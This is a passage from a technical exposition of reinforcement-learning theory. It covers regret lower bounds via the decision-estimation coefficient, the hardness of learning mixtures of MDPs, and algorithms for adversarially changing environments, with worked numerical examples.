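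For example, a tree with eight leaves has 15 states, or 16 with the final state. With three actions and ten steps, the agent reaches a leaf in three steps and has seven left, so there are 8 · 2 · 7 = 112 combinations. All members have the same transition probabilities, so an episode tests only one combination even though the agent sees the whole trajectory. The problem is therefore equivalent to a bandit with 112 arms. In general, the number of combinations is at least HSA/8 when the horizon is at least twice the depth of the tree, and the coefficient is at least HSA/(384γ). The factor H comes from the waiting action, because the agent has to find the right time as well as the right place.

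### From the coefficient to regret

The lower bound on regret takes the coefficient over only part of the class. Let ℳ_ε(M̄) be the set of models whose best value exceeds that of M̄ by at most ε. Foster and colleagues prove that for every M̄ in the class, every γ above the order of √T and every algorithm, there is a model on which the algorithm has regret of at least order

min{ T · dec_γ(ℳ_ε(M̄), M̄), γ }, with ε of order γ/T,

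up to logarithms. This holds with a positive probability that may be small. A second theorem bounds the average regret, but it uses a stricter restriction, in which the regret of every decision must be within ε of its regret in the reference.

The proof follows the same steps as the bandit argument. Let p̄ be the average distribution of the algorithm's decisions over T rounds in the reference model. Since p̄ is one of the distributions the learner could play in the DEC game, the opponent has a reply M for which

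(regret of p̄ in M) ≥ dec_γ + γ·I,

where I is the average squared Hellinger distance between M and M̄ under p̄.

The algorithm will behave somewhat differently in M than in M̄, so the proof has to relate the two. If a quantity always lies between 0 and R, its average in M̄ is at most three times its average in M, plus 4R times the squared Hellinger distance between the complete records. This distance is at most T·I times a logarithmic factor. The proof applies the inequality to the regret per round. If R is a small enough multiple of γ/T, the extra term is smaller than γ·I, which offsets it and leaves regret of at least about dec_γ/3 per round in M.

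The cap R on regret per round corresponds to a total regret of order γ. If the algorithm exceeds this total with more than a small probability in M or in M̄, it has regret of order γ there, which is why the theorem's bound contains a minimum.

Because the theorem covers so many problems, its constants are poor. The second theorem's bound for a bandit is about √(AT)/3,800. For ten arms and a million rounds this is less than 1, whereas the direct argument gave 510. The theorem is useful for finding how regret grows with A, T and other quantities, but not for predicting how many episodes a particular problem requires.

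### The bounds recovered in 2021

Foster and colleagues tested the theorem by comparing its results with the optimal rates for nine problems, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the horizon. In the table, d is the number of dimensions or features, and Δ is the gap between the best and second-best arm. A linear MDP has rewards and transition probabilities that are linear in known features.

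| Problem | Lower bound from the DEC | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-armed bandit | √(AT) | the same |
| Finite-armed bandit with gap Δ | A/Δ | the same |
| Linear bandit | √(dT) | d√T |
| Bandit with similar rewards at nearby points | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | the same |
| Bandit with ReLU rewards | exponential in d | the same |
| Finite-state MDP | √(HSAT) | the same |
| Linear MDP | √(dT) | d√T |
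| MDP with linear Q⋆ | exponential in d | the same |
| Deterministic MDP with linear Q⋆ | d | the same |

The exponential bounds are capped at T, since regret can't exceed the number of rounds. For bandits with A arms and a gap Δ, the bound is more precisely min{ΔT, A/Δ}. With ten arms and a gap of 0.1, regret grows linearly for roughly the first thousand rounds, and the total is of order 100.

For linear bandits and linear MDPs, the lower bound is too small by a factor of √d. With 100 dimensions and a million rounds, the bound is of order 10,000, while the optimal regret is of order 100,000. The missing factor reflects the difficulty of estimation, which these proofs don't account for. The two cases have the same proof because a linear bandit is a linear MDP with a single step.

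Measures such as the Bellman rank don't give lower bounds of this kind, because they can be large for classes that are easy to learn.

### Exponential hardness with simple reward functions

A class of functions described by only d numbers can be exponentially hard to learn. In the ReLU bandit, the mean reward of a vector π is max{⟨θ, π⟩ − b, 0}, where θ is unknown and b is known. For a suitable b, the reward is zero everywhere except in a small region around θ. High-dimensional space contains exponentially many such regions that barely overlap, and the learner has to search among them for the right one. Foster and colleagues prove that for d ≥ 16 the coefficient is at least the smaller of exp(d/8)/(24γ) and ⅛. For d = 200, it stays at ⅛ or more until γ reaches about 24 billion. Reversing the sign of the reward function makes it concave, and the regret needed to learn it is then only polynomial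 in d.

The same difficulty can arise in reinforcement learning, for example in MDPs with a linear optimal value function Q⋆. The agent knows d features of every state and action, and that Q⋆ is a weighted sum of them. If the horizon is 1, this is a linear bandit, and every reward is a noisy sample of Q⋆. With a longer horizon, Q⋆ also includes the reward the agent would earn later by acting optimally. An agent that hasn't yet learned to act optimally can't sample this part directly, so linearity helps much less.

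For at least 512 features and at least two steps, Foster and colleagues construct a family whose coefficient is at least 1/48 for all γ up to min{2ᴴ, exp(d/1024)}/512. With a horizon of 30 and about 21,300 features, this limit is roughly two million. Choosing γ slightly larger than T in the regret theorem makes ε large enough to include the whole family, so every algorithm has regret of order at least min{2ᴴ, 2^(cd), T} for some constant c > 0, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm therefore can't avoid losing a constant amount per episode until the number of episodes is exponential in d or H.

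Foster and colleagues credit the first exponential lower bound for this problem to Weisz and colleagues. Wang and colleagues showed that the bound remains exponential even if the best action is better than every other action by a constant margin. These results require randomness. When rewards and transitions are deterministic, an algorithm by Wen and Van Roy has regret of order dH, and the lower bound from the DEC is of order d.

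### Why the alternatives have to be near the reference

Localisation is the restriction to models whose best value is not much higher than that of the reference. The regret of a decision π in M is the sum of three terms:

- its regret in M̄;
- the amount by which its value in M̄ exceeds its value in M;
- the amount by which the best value in M exceeds the best value in M̄.

The first term is small if the algorithm has low regret in the reference model, and the second is small on average if the data barely distinguish the two models. The third can still be large, because the best decision in M may be one the algorithm has hardly tried. The proof needs a bound on all three terms for the rare runs in which regret in M exceeds the cap R, and localisation bounds the third by ε.

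An example from Foster and Rakhlin shows that the theorem would be false for the penalised DEC without localisation. In this version of the problem with a costly test, the test works with probability β = 1/√T and there are T² ordinary arms. Over a million rounds, a learner that repeats the test until it works needs about a thousand attempts, each adding at most 1 to its regret. It then plays the best arm and loses nothing more, so its expected regret is at most about 1,000. The unrestricted coefficient at the reference M₀, in which every ordinary arm gives ½, is at least about 1/(4 + 16γβ). If the theorem applied to this coefficient, it would imply regret of about 7,800, ignoring constants and logarithms. In general it would imply regret of order T^(3/4), although √T is achievable. The implied bound is too high because the one-round game counts the loss from testing in every round, although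 the learner can stop testing after one success.

Localisation corrects this. The best value is ½ in M₀ and 1 in the other models. At γ = 7,800, ε is about 0.008, so the restricted class around M₀ contains no other model. It includes the other models only when ε reaches ½, which requires γ of about 500,000. The coefficient is then so small that the implied regret is about 125, or of order √T.

For the standard bandit, localisation barely weakens the lower bound. The best value in each alternative exceeds the reference's by Δ = A/(12γ), while ε is of order γ/T. The alternatives therefore satisfy the restriction once γ is of order √(AT), which is also the value that gives the optimal rate.

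Foster and colleagues give conditions under which localisation can't matter much. One example is a class of bandits with normally distributed noise in which multiplying all of a model's mean rewards by a number between 0 and 1 always gives another model in the class. Multiplying the rewards by ε brings the alternatives closer to the reference, and it multiplies regret by ε and information by about ε². The opponent can therefore offset the lower regret with a smaller penalty. If the unrestricted coefficient is C/γ, the worst-case restricted one is at least about an eleventh of that.

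A similar argument shows which classes are learnable, meaning that some algorithm guarantees regret of order Tᵖ for some p < 1. Suppose a class contains all mixtures of its members and includes a model in which every decision earns the same average reward. Foster and colleagues prove that the class is not learnable if its DEC falls more slowly than every power of 1/γ. It is learnable if the DEC falls faster than some power of 1/γ and the estimation complexity grows more slowly than some power of T with exponent below 1.

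Later work improved the regret theorem. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) strengthened the step that relates the algorithm's behavior in two models, but kept localisation as a separate restriction. In 2023, Foster and colleagues removed that restriction by using the constrained DEC.

The 2021 theorem also requires the reference model to belong to the class. The reference models in this section all do, since a bandit whose arms are all fair coins is still a bandit.

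## Lower-bound proofs from mixtures of Markov decision processes

In 2021, Kwon and colleagues mixed several combination locks so that the agent still sees every state but can no longer tell from a failure which action was wrong. Each MDP in the mixture is easy to learn on its own, but the number of episodes needed to learn the mixture grows exponentially with the number of MDPs. The DEC of a class containing such mixtures is also exponentially large.

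### Three MDPs and a secret sequence

A small example has three MDPs, two actions and a secret sequence of two actions. The agent starts in state 1 and tries to move forward to state 2 and then to state 3. The secret sequence determines which action is correct in state 1 and which is correct in state 2. If an action doesn't move the agent forward, it leads to a dead end, where the agent stays until the episode is over. The MDPs share these states but respond differently to the agent's actions:

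- In MDP 1, a correct action moves the agent forward and a wrong one leads to the dead end.
- MDP 2 reverses this rule in state 1, so a correct action leads to the dead end and a wrong one moves the agent forward. In state 2 it works like MDP 1.
- MDP 3 moves the agent forward from state 1 whatever it does, and reverses the rule in state 2.

The environment picks one of the three MDPs with equal probability before each episode. Every episode ends with a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is ½ + Δ if the agent has reached state 3 in MDP 1, and ½ otherwise. These transition rules follow the restatement in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024).

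| Agent's actions | MDP 1 | MDP 2 | MDP 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, correct | state 3 | dead end after action 1 | dead end after action 2 |
| correct, wrong | dead end after action 2 | dead end after action 1 | state 3 |
| wrong, correct | dead end after action 1 | state 3 | dead end after action 2 |
| wrong, wrong | dead end after action 1 | dead end after action 2 | state 3 |

Every row contains the same three outcomes in a different order. In state 1, either action moves the agent forward in two of the three MDPs, so the chance of advancing is ⅔. If the agent advances after a correct action, it must be in MDP 1 or MDP 3, with equal probability. In state 2, each action moves the agent forward in exactly one of these two MDPs, so the chance of advancing is ½ for either action. The same holds if the agent advances after a wrong action, except that it must then be in MDP 2 or MDP 3.

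The states the agent sees therefore have the same distribution whatever it does, and only the final coin flip gives information about the secret. An agent that plays the correct sequence reaches state 3 only in MDP 1, where the coin is biased. With any other sequence, it reaches state 3 only in MDP 2 or MDP 3, where the coin is fair. The agent has to test whole sequences, much like an agent that can't see the states of a lock.

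### Longer secrets

With n MDPs, the chain has n states and the secret has n − 1 actions. MDP 1 again follows the normal rule everywhere. For k ≥ 2, MDP k ignores the agent's actions before state k − 1, reverses the rule in state k − 1, and follows the normal rule from state k to state n − 1.

The same cancellation happens at every step. When the agent arrives in state h, exactly one of the first h MDPs is still possible, and it follows the normal rule there. MDP h + 1 reverses the rule, and in all later MDPs the action has no effect. Whatever the agent does, one of these n − h + 1 MDPs sends it to the dead end and the others move it forward, so its chance of advancing is (n − h)/(n − h + 1). The product of these chances, 1/n, is the probability that it reaches state n.

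Suppose there are ten actions and seven MDPs, so the secret is one of a million sequences. To simplify the counting, let the reward be 1 in state 7 of MDP 1 and 0 everywhere else. The agent reaches state 7 in one episode out of seven. If it gets no reward there, it can rule out the sequence it just played. If it reaches the dead end, it learns nothing about the secret. On average it has to test half a million sequences, which takes about 3.5 million episodes.

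An agent that always faces MDP 1 makes at most nine mistakes in each of six states, so it fails at most 54 episodes before it knows the secret. The mixture would also be easy if the agent were told after each episode which MDP it had faced. MDP 1 comes up in one episode out of seven, so the agent would need about 380 episodes on average to collect 54 failures in it. Kwon and colleagues prove that, with this information, an agent can learn any mixture in a polynomial number of episodes. Their algorithm has regret of order HS√(nAHT), up to logarithms, compared with what the available planning method could achieve if it knew the mixture.

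### The bound on the coefficient

The construction gives one mixture for each of the N = A^(n−1) possible secrets. The reference model is a plain MDP that moves the agent forward from state h with probability (n − h)/(n − h + 1), regardless of its action, and always ends with a fair coin flip. Let w be the probability that a policy's actions on the way to state n match the secret of a given mixture. For any policy, w sums to 1 over the N mixtures.

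The best policy in a mixture earns Δ/n more than a policy that never plays the secret, so a policy that plays the secret with probability w has regret (Δ/n)·(1 − w). The mixture and the reference produce different data only if the agent plays the secret and reaches state n, which happens with probability w/n. The squared Hellinger distance between the biased coin and a fair one is at most 3Δ², so the squared Hellinger distance between the mixture and the reference is at most w·3Δ²/n.

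The mixtures are therefore a hard family in the sense of the previous section, with α = Δ/n, β = 3Δ²/n and δ = 0. The general lower bound for such families becomes

dec_γ ≥ Δ/(2n) − 3γΔ²/(nN).

The right-hand side is largest at Δ = N/(12γ), where it equals

N/(48nγ).

This requires Δ < ½, that is, γ > N/6. As γ approaches N/6, the bound approaches 1/(8n), and the coefficient is at least this large for smaller γ. With ten actions and seven MDPs, the coefficient stays at or above 0.018 until γ reaches about 167,000.

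For single MDPs, the coefficient is at most 26·H²SA/γ, even if the reference model is a mixture. The exponential bound arises because the opponent may also choose a mixture. With ten actions and twelve MDPs, the chain takes 12 steps and has 13 states, including the dead end. If γ exceeds N/6, the coefficient for mixtures is then at least 174 million/γ. The coefficient for single MDPs is at most 487,000/γ. With seven MDPs, the constants in the two bounds are too loose to show a difference.

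The reference model is in the class, so the regret theorem from the previous section applies. Once T exceeds order nN, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(NT/n) on some mixture, up to logarithmic factors. This is the rate one would expect from an N-armed bandit that gives useful feedback in only one round out of n.

### Correcting the published constant

In their 2022 paper on adversarial decision making, Foster and colleagues state a bound of

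A^K/(24γ), with K = min{S − 1, H},

for mixtures of MDPs with S states, A actions and horizon H, when γ is at least A^K/6. The exponent is the number of MDPs, not one less, because they follow the original version of the construction. There, the last reward also depends on the agent's action in the final chain state, so the secret has one more action.

The proof in the paper's appendix needs two corrections. As printed, the proof has each MDP after the first reverse the rule one state too late. With three MDPs, a correct first action would then always move the agent forward, while a wrong one would do so with probability ⅔. An agent could detect this difference and work out the secret, one action at a time.

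The proof also calculates the information in the final reward as if the agent didn't know which state it was in. Suppose there are three MDPs and Δ = 0.3. Averaged over all endings, the secret sequence raises the chance of a reward from 0.5 to 0.6, which gives a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0101. But the agent can see whether it is in state 3, where the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Since it gets there one time in three, the squared distance over the whole episode is 0.0342.

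Correcting the placement of the reversal and the distance gives a bound of A^K/(48Kγ), which is smaller than the published bound by a factor of 2K. The visible final state accounts for the factor of K, and an arithmetic error accounts for the factor of 2. For eight states, seven steps and ten actions, the corrected bound is about 29,800/γ instead of 417,000/γ. The paper's conclusions depend on the exponent, which doesn't change. Foster and colleagues use the result to show how hard learning becomes when an adversary can change the MDP between episodes.

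### The number of MDPs in the exponent

The chain uses only one state per step. With more states available, Kwon and colleagues replace each state of the chain with a small tree, as in the hard family for single MDPs, and each combination of leaf and action counts as one large action. If n trees share S states, each tree offers on the order of SA/n large actions. Finding a policy within ε of the best then takes at least order

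(SA/n)ⁿ/ε²

episodes. With 100 states and ten actions, (SA/n)ⁿ is 250,000 for two MDPs, 37 million for three and 3.9 billion for four.

The exponent is the number of MDPs, n, not the horizon, so the bound does not rule out efficient learning when n is small. Similarly, if the class allows mixtures of at most n MDPs, the exponent in the DEC bound of Foster and colleagues is min{S − 1, H, n}. It reaches min{S − 1, H} only because the convex hull contains mixtures of any number of MDPs.

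For deterministic MDPs, Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about H·(SA)ⁿ episodes, up to factors that depend only on n. If the same action in the same situation can have different results, the hidden MDPs must disagree there, and the result narrows down which one the agent is in. The agent repeats each action sequence on the order of n·log n times, which is enough to see every result that any of the MDPs can produce. It then adds the informative results to its description of the current state. Each such result rules out at least one MDP, so the description never needs more than n − 1 of them. This gives the agent a single MDP with on the order of (SA)ⁿ states, in which it can plan as usual.

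When transitions are random, a single result no longer rules anything out. Kwon and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the sample complexity is still polynomial for a fixed number of MDPs, but did not prove it.

### Mixtures that differ only in their rewards

The hard construction depends on transitions that differ between the MDPs. In *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022), Kwon, Efroni and colleagues study mixtures in which all the MDPs have the same transition probabilities and only the rewards depend on the hidden choice. The agent can learn to reach every state as it would in an ordinary MDP. It then has to learn how rewards within an episode are related, because early rewards help it predict later ones.

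Knowing the average reward of each action and how pairs of rewards are related is not enough for this. Suppose each episode consists of flips of a single hidden coin. In one mixture, the coin's success probability is 0.3 or 0.7, each with probability ½. In another, it is 0.4 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2. In both mixtures, one flip succeeds with probability 0.5 and two flips both succeed with probability 0.29, so an agent that flips the coin twice per episode can never tell the mixtures apart. Three flips all succeed with probability 0.185 in the first mixture and 0.197 in the second, so an agent that flips three times per episode can tell them apart with enough episodes.

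A mixture of n coins has 2n − 1 unknown numbers: n success probabilities and n − 1 free weights. Earlier research on mixtures of distributions showed that the relations among up to 2n − 1 outcomes determine all the others. The algorithm of Kwon and colleagues therefore estimates how likely each combination of rewards is within an episode for groups of up to d = min{2n − 1, H} state-action pairs. It collects more data on groups that some policy can visit with high probability. It then finds any mixture that fits all the estimates and plays the best policy for that mixture.

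The learned mixture may differ from the true one. For example, if the agent can visit each state only once per episode, it never sees two rewards from the same state-action pair in one episode, so the data may not determine the hidden reward probabilities. This does no harm, because a relation that cannot be observed under any policy does not affect any policy's value. Kwon and colleagues prove that two mixtures with similar observable relations produce similar trajectories under every policy, including policies that use the whole history.

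The algorithm needs on the order of (SA)^d/ε² episodes, multiplied by the d-th power of a polynomial in H and the number of possible reward values. For two MDPs, a better dependence on states and actions reduces this to (SA)²/ε², ignoring the dependence on H, which is 40,000 for ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1. An earlier algorithm for this case had ε⁴ in the denominator, which is unavoidable if the goal is to recover the hidden rewards themselves. If the rewards in each hidden MDP are deterministic, the exponent falls from order n to order log n.

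They also prove a lower bound of (SA)^(c√n)/ε² for some constant c > 0, so the sample complexity isn't polynomial in n even when the MDPs share transitions. The exponents in the two bounds are far apart. For a hundred MDPs and a long horizon, the upper bound has exponent 199 and the lower bound has exponent 10c.

### Latent bandits

A mixture of bandits is a mixture of Markov decision processes with only one state. In *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) give the example of a website that can recommend only a few items before a visitor leaves. Each visit is an episode of H recommendations, and the hidden choice is the type of visitor. With 1,000 items, three recommendations and a yes-or-no response to each, there are 2,000³, or 8 billion, possible histories, so treating each history as a separate state is impractical.

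The number of episodes needed is at most

poly(A) + poly(n, H)^min{n, H},

where poly stands for a polynomial and the dependence on ε is left out. The number of arms no longer appears under the exponent. With n types of visitor, there are only n lists of reward probabilities, so these lists span a space of at most n dimensions, however many arms there are. A small set of well-chosen arms is enough to determine the probabilities for all the others. The algorithm needs to study higher-order relations only among these core arms, and it infers the rest.

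This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound for mixtures of MDPs. That bound depends on a distant state being hard to reach when the route to it differs between the hidden MDPs, whereas in a bandit every arm is available in every round.

If the types of visitor are clearly different, a learner can also identify a visitor's type from a long episode. Suppose that for any two of the n types, at least one of the A arms has reward probabilities that differ by at least g. Earlier methods, which group episodes by type, need episodes of about A/g² rounds. Kwon and colleagues show that about n²/g² rounds are enough for learning with polynomially many episodes. For 1,000 arms, two types and g = 0.5, the required length falls from 4,000 rounds to 16, ignoring constants and logarithms.

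Other work on latent bandits usually assumes that the agent knows every arm's mean reward for each hidden type and only has to find out which type it faces over one long run. *Latent Order Bandits* (2026) assumes only that the agent knows a full or partial ranking of the arms for each type. In *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026), the hidden state changes during the run according to a Markov chain, and the regret is of order T^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors. Both settings differ from the episodic problem, in which a new hidden type is drawn at the start of each short episode.

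### Any mixture of a fixed number of MDPs

Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, proved the 2021 conjecture that the sample complexity is polynomial when the number of MDPs is fixed. Their algorithm assumes nothing about how the MDPs differ and only requires a horizon longer than 2n.

The algorithm keeps every candidate mixture that fits the past data almost as well as possible. In each iteration, it looks for a policy under which two of the remaining candidates predict clearly different trajectories. It considers only memoryless policies, which choose actions based on the current state and step number. If it finds one, it adds it to a collection of test policies and gathers new data. Otherwise, it returns the best policy for any one of the remaining candidates.

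To gather data, the agent switches between test policies at up to 2n − 1 points during an episode, sometimes taking a random action at a switch, instead of running the new policy from start to finish. This lets it observe combinations of events that no single test policy would produce often enough. The limit of 2n − 1 is the same as for reward-only mixtures. Searching only memoryless policies is enough because two mixtures that produce nearly the same trajectories under all of them also do so under policies with memory, up to a factor that is polynomial for fixed n.

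The proof that the algorithm stops uses a form of coverage. In an ordinary MDP, it is enough to cover every state-action pair that a policy visits, but Kwon and colleagues give a counterexample for mixtures. Their form of coverage compares the chances of seeing up to 2n − 1 events together, separately for each hidden MDP. The agent can't measure these chances because it doesn't know which MDP it is in. But the proof shows that every new test policy at least doubles the chance of getting from some state to another within one of the hidden MDPs. A probability can double only so many times before it reaches 1, so the number of iterations is at most of order nS²H, up to logarithmic factors.

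The number of episodes is of order

(n⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷)^(2n−1)/ε²,

up to logarithms and some further factors. For two MDPs with ten states, two actions and five steps, the part before the division by ε² is already about 10⁴⁰. The same example has only 3.2 million possible sequences of five states and actions, so simple enumeration would be far cheaper. The theorem matters for long episodes, since the number of sequences grows exponentially with H and the new bound only polynomially. For general mixtures, there is still a large gap between this bound and (SA/n)ⁿ/ε², because the upper bound contains S to the power 6(2n − 1) while the lower bound contains S to the power n.

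Kwon and colleagues explain that they didn't use the Bellman rank or a similar existing complexity measure because these measures assume that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Treating the whole history as the state restores this property, but it is then unclear how to analyse the measures without an exponential dependence on the horizon.

### Episodes long enough to identify the MDP

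The MDPs in the hard construction behave identically in most states. MDP 1 and MDP 2, for example, differ only in state 1 and in the final reward. If the MDPs differ everywhere, the agent can work out which one it is in, and the exponential lower bound no longer applies once episodes are long enough.

Kwon and colleagues proposed the first condition of this kind in 2021, which they called strong separation. For every state and action, the distributions of the next state and reward must differ by at least a fixed amount δ between any two MDPs. Their polynomial bounds also required a good initial estimate of the mixture, or further assumptions that let the agent obtain one. In their simulations with seven MDPs, 15 states, three actions and 30 steps, the algorithm found the optimal policy when it started from a good estimate but settled on a worse policy when it started from a random one.

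The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues removes these extra requirements and finds nearly the exact episode length at which learning becomes feasible. It measures separation in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the agent has watched W steps and guesses the most likely MDP, its chance of error is at most

n·exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2).

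For seven MDPs and δ = 0.2, reducing the error to at most 1% takes about 330 steps. For δ = 0.5, about 54 steps are enough. In general, for n MDPs and an error of at most ε, the required number of steps is of order log(n/ε)/δ².

Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn all strongly separated mixtures from polynomially many episodes if the horizon is much shorter than this. Their proof starts with the hard construction and adds an irrelevant signal to every state, like a light whose colour changes at random. They split each MDP into many copies with different colour frequencies, so that any two copies are at least δ apart. They choose the frequencies so that, averaged over each original MDP's copies, the colour sequence in a short episode has almost the same distribution for all the original MDPs. The copies then meet the separation condition, but the signal gives the agent almost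 no information about which original MDP it is in.

For horizons of at least (10·log(nS/(εδ)) + C)/δ², where C is a constant, their algorithm needs on the order of n²S⁴A²H⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With seven MDPs, ten states, two actions, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the horizon must be at least about 2,600 + 25C steps. The condition from 2021 requires on the order of 100,000 steps for the same numbers, ignoring constants. The upper and lower bounds on the horizon now differ only by constants and the logarithms of S and 1/δ.

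The threshold is even sharper if m steps are always enough to identify the MDP with certainty. Chen and colleagues show that a horizon of 2m then suffices for learning in a polynomial number of episodes. Their analysis splits each episode into two parts. The agent identifies the MDP in the first, and the second is long enough to distinguish the MDPs again. If the horizon is k steps shorter than 2m, some mixtures require on the order of A^(k−1) episodes. For m = 20 and ten actions, 40 steps are enough, but with 30 steps some mixtures require on the order of a billion episodes.

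In a simpler version of the identification problem, there are no actions, and the learner has to group trajectories by the Markov chain that generated them. *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (2025) proves that the error rate can't fall faster than exp(−2HD), where D measures how different the chains are, and gives a method whose error also falls exponentially in H. The method needs a horizon of at least order S², and longer if the starting state affects the chains for a long time, whereas the lower bound covers all horizons of two or more steps. The paper attributes this gap to the lower bound, which is probably too weak because its proof assumes the learner knows the transition probabilities.

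Even an agent that knows the mixture exactly may be unable to compute a good policy. Finding the best policy for a general mixture is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For strongly separated mixtures, Chen and colleagues give a planning method whose running time is of order (SA)^(2·log(n/ε)/δ²) times a polynomial. With seven MDPs, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is about 330. They prove, under a standard conjecture about the hardness of logic problems, that no method can do much better in general. Longer episodes make a separated mixture easier to learn but don't reduce planning time.

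## Bounds for environments that change between episodes

Some environments change in no fixed pattern, for instance because other people or programs respond to the agent's actions. In the worst case, an adversary chooses a new model from the class ℳ before every episode. In their 2022 paper on adversarial decision making, Foster and colleagues prove that the difficulty of this problem depends on dec_γ(co(ℳ)), the DEC of the convex hull. In the game that defines this DEC, both the opponent's model and the reference model may be mixtures.

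### Regret against an adversary

In each of T rounds, the learner picks a distribution over policies and the adversary picks a model Mᵗ from ℳ. The learner then draws a policy πᵗ and observes a reward and a trajectory from Mᵗ(πᵗ). The adversary can react to everything that happened in earlier rounds, but it doesn't know which policy the learner is about to draw. If fᵗ gives the values of policies in Mᵗ, the regret is

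Reg(T) = max over π of Σₜ [ fᵗ(π) − fᵗ(πᵗ) ].

The learner competes with the best single policy in hindsight because no learner can match the best policy for each round. Suppose a fair coin decides before every round which of two arms gives reward 1 and which gives 0. Over T rounds, any learner earns T/2 on average, while choosing the right arm every time would earn T. The better single arm in hindsight earns only T/2 plus an amount of order √T.

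Regret can also be negative. If arm 1 gives reward 1 only in the first half of the T rounds and arm 2 only in the second half, playing either arm throughout yields a total reward of T/2, but a learner that quickly detects the switch gets almost T.

An adversary can draw each episode's MDP independently from a fixed distribution. The agent's data then have the same distribution as in an unchanging mixture. The best policy in hindsight earns at least as much as the best policy for the mixture, so the expected regret is at least that of learning the mixture. For example, an adversary that chooses at random among the seven lock-like MDPs of the previous section forces the agent to search through a million secret sequences.

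Any lower bound for mixtures is thus also a lower bound for changing environments. The adversary in this argument ignores the learner. Foster and colleagues also show that a small DEC of the hull is enough to protect against every adversary, including those that react to the learner and might be expected to do far more damage. They call this the more surprising half of their result.

### The upper bound

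Let Π be the set of policies, assumed finite. For any γ chosen in advance, an algorithm of Foster and colleagues guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

Reg(T) ≤ T · dec_γ(co(ℳ)) + 16γ · log(|Π|/δ).

The E2D bound for fixed environments has the same form, but the opponent in its game must pick a model from ℳ, even if the reference is a mixture. The E2D bound also contains the logarithm of the number of models, which the bound here replaces with the logarithm of the number of policies. A learner that may meet each model only once can't estimate it, but it can keep track of how well each policy would have done.

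For a bandit with ten arms, the coefficient is at most 9/(4γ), as in the fixed case. With a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the best γ is about 143, which gives a bound of about 31,500, or 0.03 per round.

### Exploration-by-Optimization

The algorithm builds on EXP3, a bandit method. After each pull, EXP3 divides the observed reward by the probability with which it chose that arm, and estimates the rewards of all other arms as 0. If it pulls an arm with probability 0.2 and gets a reward of 1, the estimate is 5. The estimate is 0 the other 80% of the time, so it is correct on average. EXP3 then favours arms with high total estimated rewards. It ignores any structure that would let one pull give information about other arms.

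Lattimore and Szepesvári introduced Exploration-by-Optimization, which computes a suitable estimator in every round. Foster and colleagues' version, ExO⁺, works as follows:

```
Inputs: model class ℳ, policies Π, learning rate η, number of rounds T

for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
  1. give every policy π a weight proportional to
     exp(η · sum of its estimated rewards so far); call the result qᵗ
  2. choose a distribution pᵗ over policies and a rule for estimating
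     rewards that together minimise the opponent's best payoff
  3. draw a policy πᵗ from pᵗ, play it, observe reward and trajectory
  4. use the rule to estimate this round's reward for every policy
```

In step 1, if η = 0.1 and two policies have estimated totals of 12 and 5, their weights are 0.67 and 0.33. In step 2, the opponent picks a model M and a rival policy π⋆. Its payoff is

average of [ fᴹ(π⋆) − fᴹ(π) ] + (1/η) · average of [ exp(η·(f̂(π′) − f̂(π⋆))) − 1 ],

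where π comes from p, π′ comes from q, and f̂ is the estimate the learner would form after playing π in M. The first average is the regret. The second is large if the estimates overrate the policies the learner currently favours or underrate the rival. The exponential makes large errors especially costly. With η = 0.1, overrating a policy by 1 relative to the rival adds about 1.05, whereas overrating it by 50 adds about 1,470. This is how the algorithm keeps the risk of very high regret small.

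The benefit of choosing the estimation rule is clearest when the learner sees every arm's reward. If each of a thousand arms is equally likely to be pulled, EXP3 estimates a reward of 1 as 1,000 for the arm it pulled and uses 0 for the rest. ExO⁺ can use the observed rewards as its estimates, and these never exceed 1.

A rival's estimated total can exceed what the weights qᵗ account for by at most log|Π|/η, by the same averaging argument for exponential weights as in the E2D proof. Relating the estimates to the true rewards for all policies at once adds another log(|Π|/δ)/η. The rest of the regret in each round is at most the value of the game in step 2. Foster and colleagues prove that this value is at most the DEC of the hull at 1/(8η) and, for the worst q, at least the DEC of the hull at 1/(4η). Setting γ = 1/(8η) gives the upper bound.

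The running time and memory of ExO⁺ grow in proportion to the number of policies, so the algorithm, like the general form of E2D, is mainly useful for proving that low regret is possible.

### A lower bound for algorithms with controlled tails

The lower bound applies to algorithms that rarely have very high regret. Suppose that for some number R and every t > 0, the probability that regret reaches t is at most R²/t². With R = 10,000, for example, regret may reach 100,000 in at most 1% of runs. Foster and colleagues prove that R must be at least of order

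T · dec_γ(co(ℳ) near M̄), for every M̄ in co(ℳ) and every γ above the order of √T,

up to logarithms and a term of order √T. As in the fixed case, "near M̄" restricts the opponent to models whose best value exceeds that of M̄ by at most order γ/T.

The proof applies a stronger version of the 2021 lower bound to the class co(ℳ), which gives a mixture that is hard to learn. The adversary draws each round's model from this mixture. The drawn models' rewards fluctuate around the mixture's averages by at most 1 per round, which accounts for the √T term.

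The condition on tails matters because average regret can be low even if regret is occasionally very large. An algorithm that loses a million with probability 0.001 and otherwise loses nothing has an average regret of 1,000 but a root-mean-square regret of about 31,600. The general lower bound applies to the sum of these two quantities, so it doesn't rule out a small average with a large root-mean-square. EXP3 has low average regret against a fixed sequence of rewards, but its regret can be proportional to T with constant probability, because negative regret in other runs offsets it in the average.

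ExO⁺ satisfies the condition if δ = 1/T². Its bound is therefore optimal up to the factor log|Π|, logarithmic factors in T, and the localisation. For the A-armed bandit, the upper bound is of order √(AT·log A) and the lower bound √(AT).

### Convex and non-convex classes

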